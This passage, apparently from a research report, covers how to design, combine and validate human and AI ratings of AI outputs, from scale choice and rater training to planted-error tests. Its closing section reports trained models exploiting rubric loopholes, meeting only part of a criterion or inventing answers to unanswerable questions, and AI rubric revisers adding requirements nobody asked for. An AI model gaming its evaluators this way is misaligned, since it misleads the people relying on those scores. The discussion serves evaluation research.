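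The length of the scale seems to matter less than who uses it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The reliability of their average scores was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. Their agreement with AI judges was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). Because the students could use fractions on every scale, the experiment tested the range of numbers more than the number of choices. It measured only agreement, so it can't show which scale is most accurate.

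A finer scale also helps little if nearly every output scores close to the top, and harder tasks are a better remedy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system for each language in WMT's 2024 evaluation almost always scored between 90 and 100. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes an expanded version of that test as mostly "solved".

### How anchors and error marks go wrong

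An anchor may combine two qualities that don't always occur together. In the scale used by Zouhar and colleagues, the top band requires complete meaning and perfectly natural wording, while the bottom band describes text that violates the meaning or is incoherent. A well-written mistranslation fits part of each, so each rater has to decide how much style should count.

*DETECT* makes the same criticism of an older five-level scale for simplified texts, which assumes that simplicity, meaning and fluency all improve together. When three experts scored the qualities separately, simplicity and meaning correlated at only 0.25. To stop good style from hiding a serious failure, *DETECT* uses the lowest score as the total if any score is below 25 out of 100. Otherwise, the total is a weighted average in which simplicity and meaning count for 40% each and fluency for 20%. A text that scores 10 for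 meaning, 90 for simplicity and 100 for fluency therefore gets 10 instead of the weighted average of 60.

Other anchors describe only tone, and raters may agree closely about tone. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, used five-point anchored scales to rate surgeons' feedback to trainees during operations. Two people rated 30 comments and agreed strongly on how encouraging the comments were (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on how timely they were (0.44).

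An AI model then scored 4,210 comments on the same scales. Trainees changed their behaviour less often after more encouraging comments (a rate ratio of 0.88, where 1 means no association) and more often after timelier ones (1.24). The lower rate doesn't mean encouragement is bad, since surgeons often encourage trainees who are already doing the right thing. Timeliness, the quality people agreed on least, was the one most strongly associated with a change in behaviour. A developer who chose criteria by agreement alone would have kept encouragement and dropped timeliness.

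Raters may also match an answer's words to an anchor without checking what the words mean. If the top anchor for factual support were "refers to the company's policy", a hurried rater might give full marks to the polite refusal in the train example, which mentions section 4 but contradicts the policy. Levashina and colleagues point out that examples can't represent every possible answer, while general descriptions are harder to apply, and they leave open which makes the better anchor. Using both, with examples in different styles, seems sensible. Raters could also copy out the sentence in the source that supports the main claim, which could help them notice when there isn't one.

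Error marking penalizes longer answers more than shorter ones with the same error rate. At one minor error per 100 words, a 400-word answer gets twice the penalty of a 200-word one. Dividing the penalty by the number of words fixes this, but then a model can lower its penalty by padding its answers. ESA avoids this choice by asking raters for an overall score, which gives their general impressions more influence.

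Raters also can't highlight missing content. ESA has a special tag for omissions, which translators can find by comparing the translation with the original. Someone rating an AI answer often has no original to compare it with, so they can easily overlook a missing warning or condition unless a rubric written beforehand lists it.

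## Using, training and combining independent raters

Even with clear criteria and a good scale, a rater can misread a question, miss an error or have a bad day. A second rater can catch some of these mistakes, but only if they judge the output independently.

### Scoring before talking

Suppose three people are rating the accuracy of an answer about antibiotics. Working alone, they would have given it 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. Instead they discuss it first, the most senior of them calls it "very thorough", and all three give it a 4. The developer sees three raters agree but has learned only one rater's opinion. The discussion has also hidden the 2, which may have come from the only person who noticed a wrong dose.

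Raters should therefore submit their scores before they discuss the answer. Discussion is still useful afterwards. If one rater points out an error that the others can check, such as a wrong dose, raters can revise their scores, and the developer can keep both sets of scores. If the only argument is that the answer sounds authoritative, the original scores should stand.

Research on interview panels shows why agreement within a group can mislead. *Employment Interview Reliability* combines 125 estimates of how well interviewers agree. Average agreement was 0.74 when interviewers sat on the same panel but 0.44 when they met the applicant separately. Panel members see the same conversation, so their agreement partly reflects how the applicant did on that occasion, which might differ in another interview.

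People who rate the same AI answer are like a panel of interviewers. They may agree about that answer, but the model might answer the same question better or worse next time. A developer who wants to know how good the model is should collect some of the ratings on new answers to the same prompt.

Structure improves reliability even when interviewers work separately. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) cite a review by Conway, Jako and Goodman in which the average reliability of individual interviews was 0.59 when highly structured and 0.37 when unstructured.

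Interviewers on panels agree more with each other, but this doesn't seem to make panels more valid. In data similar to those of McDaniel and colleagues, individual interviews appeared to predict job performance better than panels did. *Panel versus individual interviews* examines whether other differences explain this. For example, psychologists conducted more of the individual interviews, and the later performance ratings in those studies may not have been independent of the interview. So panels may be no worse in themselves, but their high agreement is not evidence that they are better.

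### Combining scores by formula

Employers often collect several opinions and then decide by discussion. Among the real hiring interviews that Levashina and colleagues reviewed, 61% had more than one interviewer, but only 19% used a formula to combine scores.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies that compared formulas with human judgment, including consensus reached in group meetings. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better, even though the people judging had at least as much information as the formulas used.

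The main reason seems to be that judges are inconsistent. A manager may weigh one applicant's work history heavily and the next one's very little. Kuncel and colleagues describe earlier research in which a formula based on a judge's own past decisions predicted better than the judge, because it applied the same weights every time.

These studies mostly concern different kinds of information about a person, such as test results and interviews, so the 50% doesn't measure how much better it is to average several ratings of one AI answer than to discuss them. But research on interviews also supports combining ratings with a formula. Extra ratings made interview scores more reliable when a formula combined them, and there was no evidence that they helped when people combined them by judgment.

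For AI ratings, the formula can be a simple average, or the median if one rater might have misunderstood the task. Each rater can still form an overall judgment after checking the criteria, as Kahneman's army interviewers did. The formula replaces only the meeting where raters would negotiate a joint score.

### What more raters can and can't fix

The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, predicts how much more reliable an average becomes as raters are added:

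reliability of the average = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two single raters. If r is 0.50, the average of five raters has a reliability of 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

However, reliability counts everything raters agree on, including their shared biases. Consider an invented set of answers whose true quality has a variance of 1.0. A presentation bias that all the raters share adds a variance of 0.5, and each rater's own error adds 1.5. As in the earlier model of a single rating, assume that the three are independent. Averaging divides only the individual error by k, so

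reliability = (1.0 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5/k)

validity = √[1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5/k)]

where validity is the correlation between the average rating and true quality.

| Raters | Variance from shared bias | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Going from one rater to five raises validity a lot, to 0.75. Adding more raters can't raise it above 0.82, because it doesn't reduce a bias the raters share. Halving the variance from that bias raises the validity of five raters to 0.80, which would otherwise take 30 raters.

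Halving the bias also lowers reliability slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81, because the raters' shared bias was part of why they agreed. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the ratings had got worse.

The calculation also assumes that each rater's own error is independent of the others'. If all five raters copy the first person to speak, their scores agree perfectly, but their validity is still 0.58, the same as a single rater's.

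Majority votes can be much less accurate than they would be if raters' errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the reference standard 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched it 80.6%. If each rating had an independent 75.1% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The raters evidently tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, perhaps because they shared a bias or because some facts were hard for anyone to check.

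### Correcting for rater severity

The many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to OpenAI's summary ratings, corrects for rater severity by estimating it together with the quality of the answers. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, it predicts the odds that a rater will give the higher one:

log(odds of a 4 instead of a 3) = answer quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold

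Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a given criterion. The threshold is how hard it is to get from a 3 to a 4. The model subtracts rater severity, so harsh raters have a positive severity.

If an answer has a quality of 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both zero, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of choosing the 4 over the 3, while a harsher rater with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance. Under the model, a 4 from the harsher rater is therefore stronger evidence of quality.

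A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores, but raters need to have scored some of the same answers. If Ana and Ben both rate the same 50 answers and Ana's scores are usually a point lower, the model can use that gap to estimate her severity and adjust the scores she gave to other answers. If no shared answers connect Ana and Ben, even through other raters, the model can't separate Ana's severity from the quality of the answers she rated. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest overlap between raters and, for example, three to five ratings per answer.

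Their version of the model also estimates how much each rater keeps to the middle of the scale. One of OpenAI's 15 raters stood out for doing this and for scoring harshly. That rater's scores helped explain why one system trained on human feedback ranked lower on raw averages than after the correction.

There is some reason to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 systems' summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Also, fitting the model separately for each system doesn't automatically put the estimates on the same scale, which may have contributed to the change in rank.

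Correcting for severity can also change decisions without making ratings more valid overall. In *Getting on the Same Page*, Hartwell and Campion simulated 9,576 ratings by 100 interviewers, then made some interviewers slightly lenient and others slightly harsh. The ratings' correlation with job performance was 0.41 before and after, but 9% of the hires changed when a simulated employer hired the top tenth of applicants. With severity differences three times as large, the correlation fell to 0.39. Adjusting for severity in three real sets of interview ratings also made almost no difference to validity.

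Severity correction doesn't remove bias that all raters share, because it only measures how raters differ from one another. Suppose an answer deserves a 3, but every rater adds a point because it sounds confident. A harsh rater gives it a 3, an average one a 4 and a lenient one a 5. The model correctly identifies the harsh and lenient raters, but its estimate of the answer's quality is about 4 because it still includes the point that every rater added.

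### Halo in trained raters

Trained raters may agree closely about how strict to be and still show a halo effect. In the audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli examined sets of student essays that two trained people had each scored. In every set, the two raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale.

For two of these sets, the raters had also scored several qualities separately. To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and checked whether the differences between its predictions and a rater's actual scores were correlated across qualities. If a rater scores an essay higher than predicted for ideas, organisation and style, an overall impression may have influenced all three scores. The table shows the average correlations, where 0 means no sign of halo.

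| Raters | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained people, modelled by themselves | 0.00–0.07 | 0.26 |
| The same people, modelled together with AI graders | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| AI graders | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |

The people's scores are the same in both rows, but the amount of halo measured depends heavily on which other raters the model includes. A likely reason is that the model treats whatever its raters agree on as the essay's true quality. If it includes only the two people, an impression they share counts as quality and is not measured as halo. When the model also includes 11 AI graders, their scores largely determine what counts as quality, so anything the two people noticed and the AI graders missed may look like halo.

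The first row could therefore be too low and the second too high. The audit suggests that trained raters can show a substantial halo effect, but it does not establish how large the effect is. Sunkavalli also considers it unresolved whether people or AI graders show a larger halo effect.

Sunkavalli found that scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the typical halo among six cheaper AI graders, from 0.31 to 0.16. This supports giving human raters a separate task for each criterion, though people may respond differently.

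### Training raters on a shared standard

*Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) reports that training raters by warning them about errors such as halo and leniency had inconsistent results, and that Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative in 1981. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a common standard for good and bad performance on each criterion.

A training session for raters of AI answers might begin with a definition of factual accuracy and an example answer for each score. Raters would then score practice answers alone, compare their scores with experts' scores, read the experts' reasons and try again with new answers.

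Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training, including frame-of-reference training, by their effects on halo, leniency and accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated that review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Most of this research is about rating employees' performance, so the benefit for AI ratings is less certain.

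These reviews measured accuracy as well as halo, which matters because raters who know they should avoid halo can spread out their scores whether or not the answer's qualities differ. Hartwell and Campion cite an early study in which training reduced interviewers' halo but did not make their ratings more valid.

Practice seems to be an important part of the training. In an experiment that tested the parts of the training separately, practice ratings made raters more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the benefit. The instruction about standards improved agreement among raters but not their accuracy.

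The choice of practice answers also matters. As with the examples on an anchored scale, the good ones shouldn't all be polished, or the training could turn a few people's bias into a shared one. The practice set should include confident answers that are wrong and plain answers that are right, preferably with planted errors so that the correct score doesn't depend only on the experts' impressions.

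### Feedback on severity

Frame-of-reference training happens before the real ratings, but raters can also learn from their past scores. Hartwell and Campion studied this at a large organisation where 118 interviewers conducted more than 20,000 interviews over four and a half years. The interviews were already highly structured, and the interviewers had 12 hours of training every year. Once a year, each interviewer received a spreadsheet with everyone's average rating under anonymous codes, and could compare their own average with the rest.

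After the first feedback spreadsheet, lenient interviewers lowered their averages from about 5.52 to 5.44 on a seven-point scale, and harsh ones raised theirs from 5.20 to 5.23. These changes are tiny, though larger than Hartwell and Campion would expect from regression to the mean. The correlation between two interviewers' ratings of the same applicant rose from 0.85 to 0.89. Among interviewers who stayed for the whole study, it later reached 0.92, then fell to 0.87. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so other changes may have contributed.

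Feedback that compares each rater's average with the other raters' could make AI ratings worse if the majority is biased. If most raters overlook errors in confident answers, a careful rater who catches them will have a low average, appear harsh and feel pressure to be more generous. Feedback should therefore also show how each rater did on answers with planted errors. A low average would then be a problem only if the rater also marked down good answers.

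### A calibration procedure for voice agents

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, describe how Salesforce prepared three people to rate recordings of a customer-support voice agent. The raters followed these steps:

1. Each person scored the same five practice recordings alone, using eight criteria on a scale of 1 to 5 with descriptions for 1, 3 and 5.
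2. They met with a moderator, went through their disagreements criterion by criterion and agreed on how to interpret unclear cases.
3. Each person then scored all 209 recordings in a different random order. They never saw the AI judge's scores, and they did not know which 57 recordings the researchers had deliberately damaged.

The raters discussed only the practice recordings, which is a sensible way to combine discussion with independence. But their chance-corrected agreement on the main recordings ranged from −0.15 to 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

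Sayyad and colleagues explain that most recordings were good, so raters had few real differences to agree about. The audio clarity scores support this, since the correlation between raters fell from 0.47 to 0.07 when the researchers left out the damaged recordings. The raters could hear obvious damage but could not consistently rank ordinary calls.

But the raters also used the scale differently. One gave an average of 3.74 for speech clarity and another 4.85, and all three were within a point of each other on only about half the recordings. Their meeting clearly hadn't produced a common standard for speech clarity. The study can't show whether calibration helped, since nobody rated the recordings without it.

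A developer could improve this procedure by having raters score a new practice set after the meeting and start the main work only once they apply the scale similarly. The developer should also write down the interpretations the raters agree on, which Salesforce's team recorded only informally, so that later raters can use them.

### Combining human and AI ratings

AI raters can add to human judgment if they make different mistakes than humans do. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations and judges whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that gave that verdict.

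The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the crowd's majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

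Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it found difficult. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output:

- **Search results and selected quotations** helped when the AI's verdict was right, raising individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, which could be chance.
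- **Reasoning and verdicts, along with the quotations,** raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong.
- **A verdict with a confidence score** also made raters worse when the AI was wrong, even though the score was fairly well calibrated.
- **Two opposing arguments**, one for each verdict, made no detectable difference, perhaps because raters ignored them.

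Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its conclusion with support for it. Quotations alone gave them useful evidence but let them draw their own conclusions. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers used majority votes for the difficult sentences, taken from raters who saw search results and quotations. Those raters took part later than the original group, and some had done the task before, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

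By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of unaided raters across all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly with the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer should therefore retest an aid as raters improve.

### Is an AI aid an independent rater?

An AI aid that shows people its verdict before they score isn't an independent rater, because its mistakes can become theirs. If five people see the same wrong verdict and three accept it, the majority is wrong, and the three votes all repeat one AI's opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people might always defer to an AI assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. The aid could then bring back the presentation effects that the rating protocol was meant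 to reduce.

Quotations are safer, but the AI still chooses which ones raters see. If it misses the only source that contradicts a claim, all the raters may miss it too. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make a decision before seeing it. Raters could therefore submit a first score, look at the evidence the AI selected and then submit a second score. The first scores remain independent, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the evidence influenced each rater.

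An AI that scores separately is more plausibly independent, but running the same AI repeatedly doesn't add independent raters. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of 12 AI graders were highly consistent after scoring an essay just once. But on three of four essay sets, even the best AI grader's scores were further from the human scores than the two human raters' scores were from each other. Repeating the scoring mostly gave a more precise estimate of each AI's biased score.

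Agreement between different AI models isn't enough either. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models answered questions about hateful comments on social media. The models agreed well on the question about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect), but moving up one response option on that question did not consistently correspond to a more hateful comment.

AI raters also need to be checked for severity before anyone averages their scores with human ones. On a 1,000-point essay scale, the average scores of Sunkavalli's 12 graders spanned 219 points, although all of them correlated about equally well with human scores. Adjusting each grader's average to match human scores on 100 essays reduced its typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which adjusting a grader's average can't fix.

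Human and AI raters sometimes detect different problems. When Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recordings by making the sound clip, the human raters' average score for audio clarity fell on all eight, while the AI's clarity score didn't fall on any. But the AI's score for natural speech fell on four of the recordings, while the human average for natural speech didn't fall on any. A recording that scores well with both is probably safer than one that scores well with only one of them.

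A developer can test whether human and AI raters are independent by comparing their mistakes on answers that have a reference standard. Suppose people misjudge 20% of the answers and the AI misjudges 15%. If their mistakes were independent, both would misjudge about 3% of the answers. If both misjudge 10%, they share many mistakes, either because they have the same biases or because some answers are hard for both. Checking whether those answers are unusually confident, long or well formatted would help to tell which.

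## Testing whether a protocol improves validity

A developer could follow all the advice so far and still not know whether its raters had become more accurate. The raters might agree more because they share a bias, or catch more errors because they now mark down everything. To find out, the developer would need to know which answers are right, vary how they sound, and have people rate the same answers with and without the protocol. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a complete structured protocol, but several studies have tested parts of one.

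### What researchers have tested so far

Hosking and colleagues varied how assertive answers sounded and checked a sample for errors themselves. But everyone who looked for errors used the same list of error types, so the experiment shows that confident wording can mislead people even when they are asked separately about factual errors, but not whether they would have done worse without that question. The researchers suggested that precise instructions, more examples and trained raters might reduce the halo effect, but did not test this.

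Yang and colleagues, who compared lawyers' rubric scores with their preferences, describe three ways to choose between rating methods when quality has no perfect measure:

- **Agreement:** see which method makes raters agree more. They may only be agreeing about surface features.
- **An outside measure:** see which method better predicts something like exam marks. This can mislead too, since a good legal brief may lose because the facts were against the client.
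- **Created differences:** make some outputs better on purpose and see which method detects it.

Yang and colleagues created the differences themselves, but their better outputs were usually also longer. The method can only separate the effect of quality from the effect of presentation if the two vary independently.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple aids for people judging AI answers. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned an AI model and could then change their answer. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. The model's answer was right for three of the four questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

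Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time at the end, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, because they moved less towards its answer. However, Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so people may just have become warier of all its answers.

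In the second experiment, some participants had guidance from a model while they researched its answers online. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and participants with and without it became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Researchers have compared scoring with and without rubrics more thoroughly for AI raters than for human raters, because AI raters are cheaper to test. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) reports 82,944 rating sessions in which four AI models scored diabetes treatment advice. Half the sessions used a rubric written for the particular patient. Some of the advice came from models that had reference documents, which should have improved it.

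Without a rubric, average scores on all seven clinical questions were between 74 and 78 out of 100. With a rubric, they were 8 to 50 points lower, and the gap between advice written with and without documents was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. The larger gap is encouraging, but the scores also became more spread out, so each point of difference meant less. The rubrics followed American diabetes guidelines. If the documents did too, advice may have scored higher for repeating the documents.

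*C2* (2026) includes a judge with no rubric, a condition missing from the human part of RubricBench. On 300 examples, one AI judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 62.4% with a randomly chosen one, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. A second judge showed the same pattern. But another model had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so it is less surprising that the "good" rubrics led judges to the preferred answer.

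| Study | Raters | Comparison | Delivery varied? | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | People | None for accuracy ratings | Yes | Researchers' own checks |
| Yang and colleagues | People | Rubric or preference | Length only, for preferences | Quality levels the researchers created |
| Zhang and colleagues | People | Good or bad rubric | No, but many pairs were misleading | Earlier preferences |
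| Recchia and colleagues | People | Simple aid or none | No | Known answers |
| Baek and colleagues | AI | Rubric or none | No | Advice written with or without documents |
| *C2* | AI | Good, bad, random or no rubric | No | Earlier preferences |

### Designing the full test

The researcher starts with questions that have certain answers, such as questions about a document. For each question, they write a correct answer and a copy with one planted error, and put both into plain and assertive wording. If a museum's website gives its Sunday closing time as 5 pm, the four versions might be:

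| | Plain | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "It closes at 5 pm on Sundays." | "It definitely closes at 5 pm on Sundays. You can rely on that." |
| **Wrong** | "It closes at 6 pm on Sundays." | "It definitely closes at 6 pm on Sundays. You can rely on that." |

The plain version has no hedge, because a hedge would change the claim. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a similar procedure for scientific work, also recommends making one known change to a verified answer. If an answer contained several errors, the researcher couldn't tell which one made a rater suspicious.

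The researcher then randomly assigns each rater to free rating or the structured protocol. Every rater sees all four kinds of answer but only one version of each question, since seeing both 5 pm and 6 pm would reveal the error. Both groups can use the same sources, and both finish by answering the same question: "Does this answer contain a factual error?"

Merely telling people to look for errors may help them find some. *Known Good, Known Bad* therefore compares neutral instructions with explicit instructions to audit the work. In a test of a rating protocol, a third group could rate freely after a one-sentence warning that some answers are wrong. If this group does as well as the group using the protocol, the developer can use the cheaper warning instead.

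The planted errors should include omissions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, AI judges graded security reports that left out a serious finding, invented one, attached one to the wrong system or exaggerated its impact. Without a rubric, one judge approved every report with a missing finding. A rubric of six hand-written checks caught all the flaws, but its author had written it with the planted problems in mind. Different people should therefore write the rubric and plant the errors, or the test will be too easy. The test should also include some real mistakes by AI models, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

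### Reading the results

Suppose raters catch the following shares of the planted errors. The numbers are invented.

| Protocol | Plain wording | Assertive wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rating | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Structured | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

Both groups catch fewer errors when the wording is assertive, but the drop is 8 points with structure and 20 without. The important comparison is between these drops. Structured raters also catch more errors in plain answers, but that alone wouldn't show that presentation swayed them less.

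The researcher needs enough judgments to tell a 12-point difference from chance. With 500 independent judgments of wrong answers in each of the four cells, its standard error is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 500] = 0.043, or 4.3 points

The difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which gives the experiment about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 100 judgments per cell, the chance would be about 25%. If structure removed 6 points instead of 12, the researcher would need roughly 2,000 judgments per cell for the same 80% chance.

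These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies the number needed by

1 + (judgments per rater − 1) × correlation between one rater's judgments

If each rater gives 10 judgments per cell and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the researcher needs about 725 judgments per cell. This estimate is somewhat cautious, because a harsh rater is harsh about both wordings, and much of that harshness cancels out when the wordings are compared. The researcher also needs many different questions, because hundreds of judgments about the same five errors would mostly show how people react to those five.

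### Counting false alarms

A protocol could achieve a high detection rate just by making raters suspicious of everything. If raters flagged 98% of all answers, they would catch nearly every error, and assertive wording would make almost no difference. Half the answers in the test should therefore be correct, so that researchers can count false alarms (correct answers marked as wrong) as well as hits (errors caught).

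The statistic d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means raters flag right and wrong answers equally often, and a higher value means they tell the two apart better.

Suppose free raters catch 60% of the errors in plain answers and wrongly flag 20% of the correct ones, while structured raters catch 70% of the errors but wrongly flag 30% of the correct answers.

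| Protocol | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rating | 60% | 20% | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 |
| Structured | 70% | 30% | 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 |

The structured raters catch more errors only because they are harsher, and they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This happened to the AI judge in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that failed most of the good answers when it used ten checks. Its d′ was about 1.4 with the ten checks, compared with 2.0 with none.

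Accuracy can be misleading if most of the test answers are wrong. One AI-written rubric for the security reports caught 98.6% of the flawed ones but passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a set with nine flawed reports for every correct one, but 52% on a set with equal numbers of each, about the same as chance.

People's willingness to flag errors also depends on their attitudes and on the form they fill in. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI suggestions about tables of emissions data. Those with more negative views of AI corrected more suggestions, including more that were already right, but were more accurate overall. When people had to supply a correction for anything they marked as wrong, they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. A protocol that makes raters justify only their criticisms could have the same effect. Asking them to copy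 out supporting evidence for claims they approve would make the effort more equal.

However, a researcher who looks only at d′ can miss a presentation effect. Suppose assertive wording lowers free raters' hit rate from 60% to 40% and their false-alarm rate from 20% to 9%. Their d′ is 1.09 for both wordings because they are more lenient towards confident answers but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still miss confident errors more often than plain ones, so the researcher should report hit and false-alarm rates for each wording as well as d′.

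### When nobody knows the right answer

The full test needs a reference standard, but some outputs don't have a reliable one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) faced this problem when testing whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. It used experienced researchers' preferences as the standard and looked for cases where the researchers agreed.

An AI model wrote three proposals for each of 45 prompts, 135 in total. For each prompt, four of ten safety researchers scored the proposals. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reporting their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not shared that discussion.

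| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effect of discussion with the effect of keeping only confident judgments. Discussion alone did not raise agreement across all judgments. The increase among confident judgments was based on only 65 comparisons after discussion, so it could be due to chance.

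The final benchmark uses only confident judgments in which the two scores were at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores matched the chosen preference about 77% of the time. In a stricter calculation, limited to the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, the scores matched 83% of the time.

Filtering like this selects easier cases without improving anyone's judgment. It also keeps cases where everyone is confident for the same bad reason, such as an impressive writing style. Baig and colleagues did not vary the proposals' writing style, so their agreement figures can't rule this out.

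Recordings of the discussions help explain why agreement was low. About a third of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or because both found the proposal confusing. Discussion can resolve many of these. Another 44% arose because the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or disagreed about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Some of these questions may have no right answer that a protocol could help raters reach.

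A developer can test part of a protocol's validity without knowing which proposal is best. If two versions of a proposal differ only in style, any consistent difference in their scores is a presentation effect. The developer can also plant a serious flaw in a proposal, for example by removing an experiment's control group, and see whether the score falls. These tests can show whether raters overlook a bad idea when it sounds good, but not whether they recognise a brilliant one.

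Sometimes the developer can wait for a better standard, such as how a proposed experiment turns out. *rTaste* (2026) compares what AI agents expected from the inexpensive experiments they proposed with how every experiment turned out. The developer could test human raters the same way. But this is slow, and outcomes have the same weakness as court verdicts, since a sensible experiment can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck.

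### Testing again after training

A protocol that passes the test may fail once a developer trains a model on its scores, because the test uses answers from a model that has never adapted to the protocol. During training, the model learns what earns high scores, including through any loopholes, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* cites research on two such loopholes. When a rubric item combines several requirements, models can exploit it by meeting only some of them. For example, if graders give credit for either half of "explains the bleeding risk and offers a safe alternative", a model can learn to do only the easier half. AI-written rubrics can also reward dishonest answers to questions that have no answer. If the rubric assumes an answer exists, a model can get credit for inventing one.

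A rubric that passes tests on one kind of task may not work on another. Ding and colleagues edited rubrics in ways that kept the criteria and passed standard checks. The edits still shifted an AI judge's preferences on other tasks by up to 27.9%, and the shift carried over to models trained on those preferences.

Rubrics can also get worse when AI models revise them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, models reviewed a hand-written rubric for ambiguities and gaps. They added requirements that the task did not include, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, they deleted a check for missing risks because it seemed too vague, and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. A developer should therefore rerun the test after any change to the rubric.

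These results concern AI judges. Human raters might notice some of the same tricks, but they can also take a rubric too literally.

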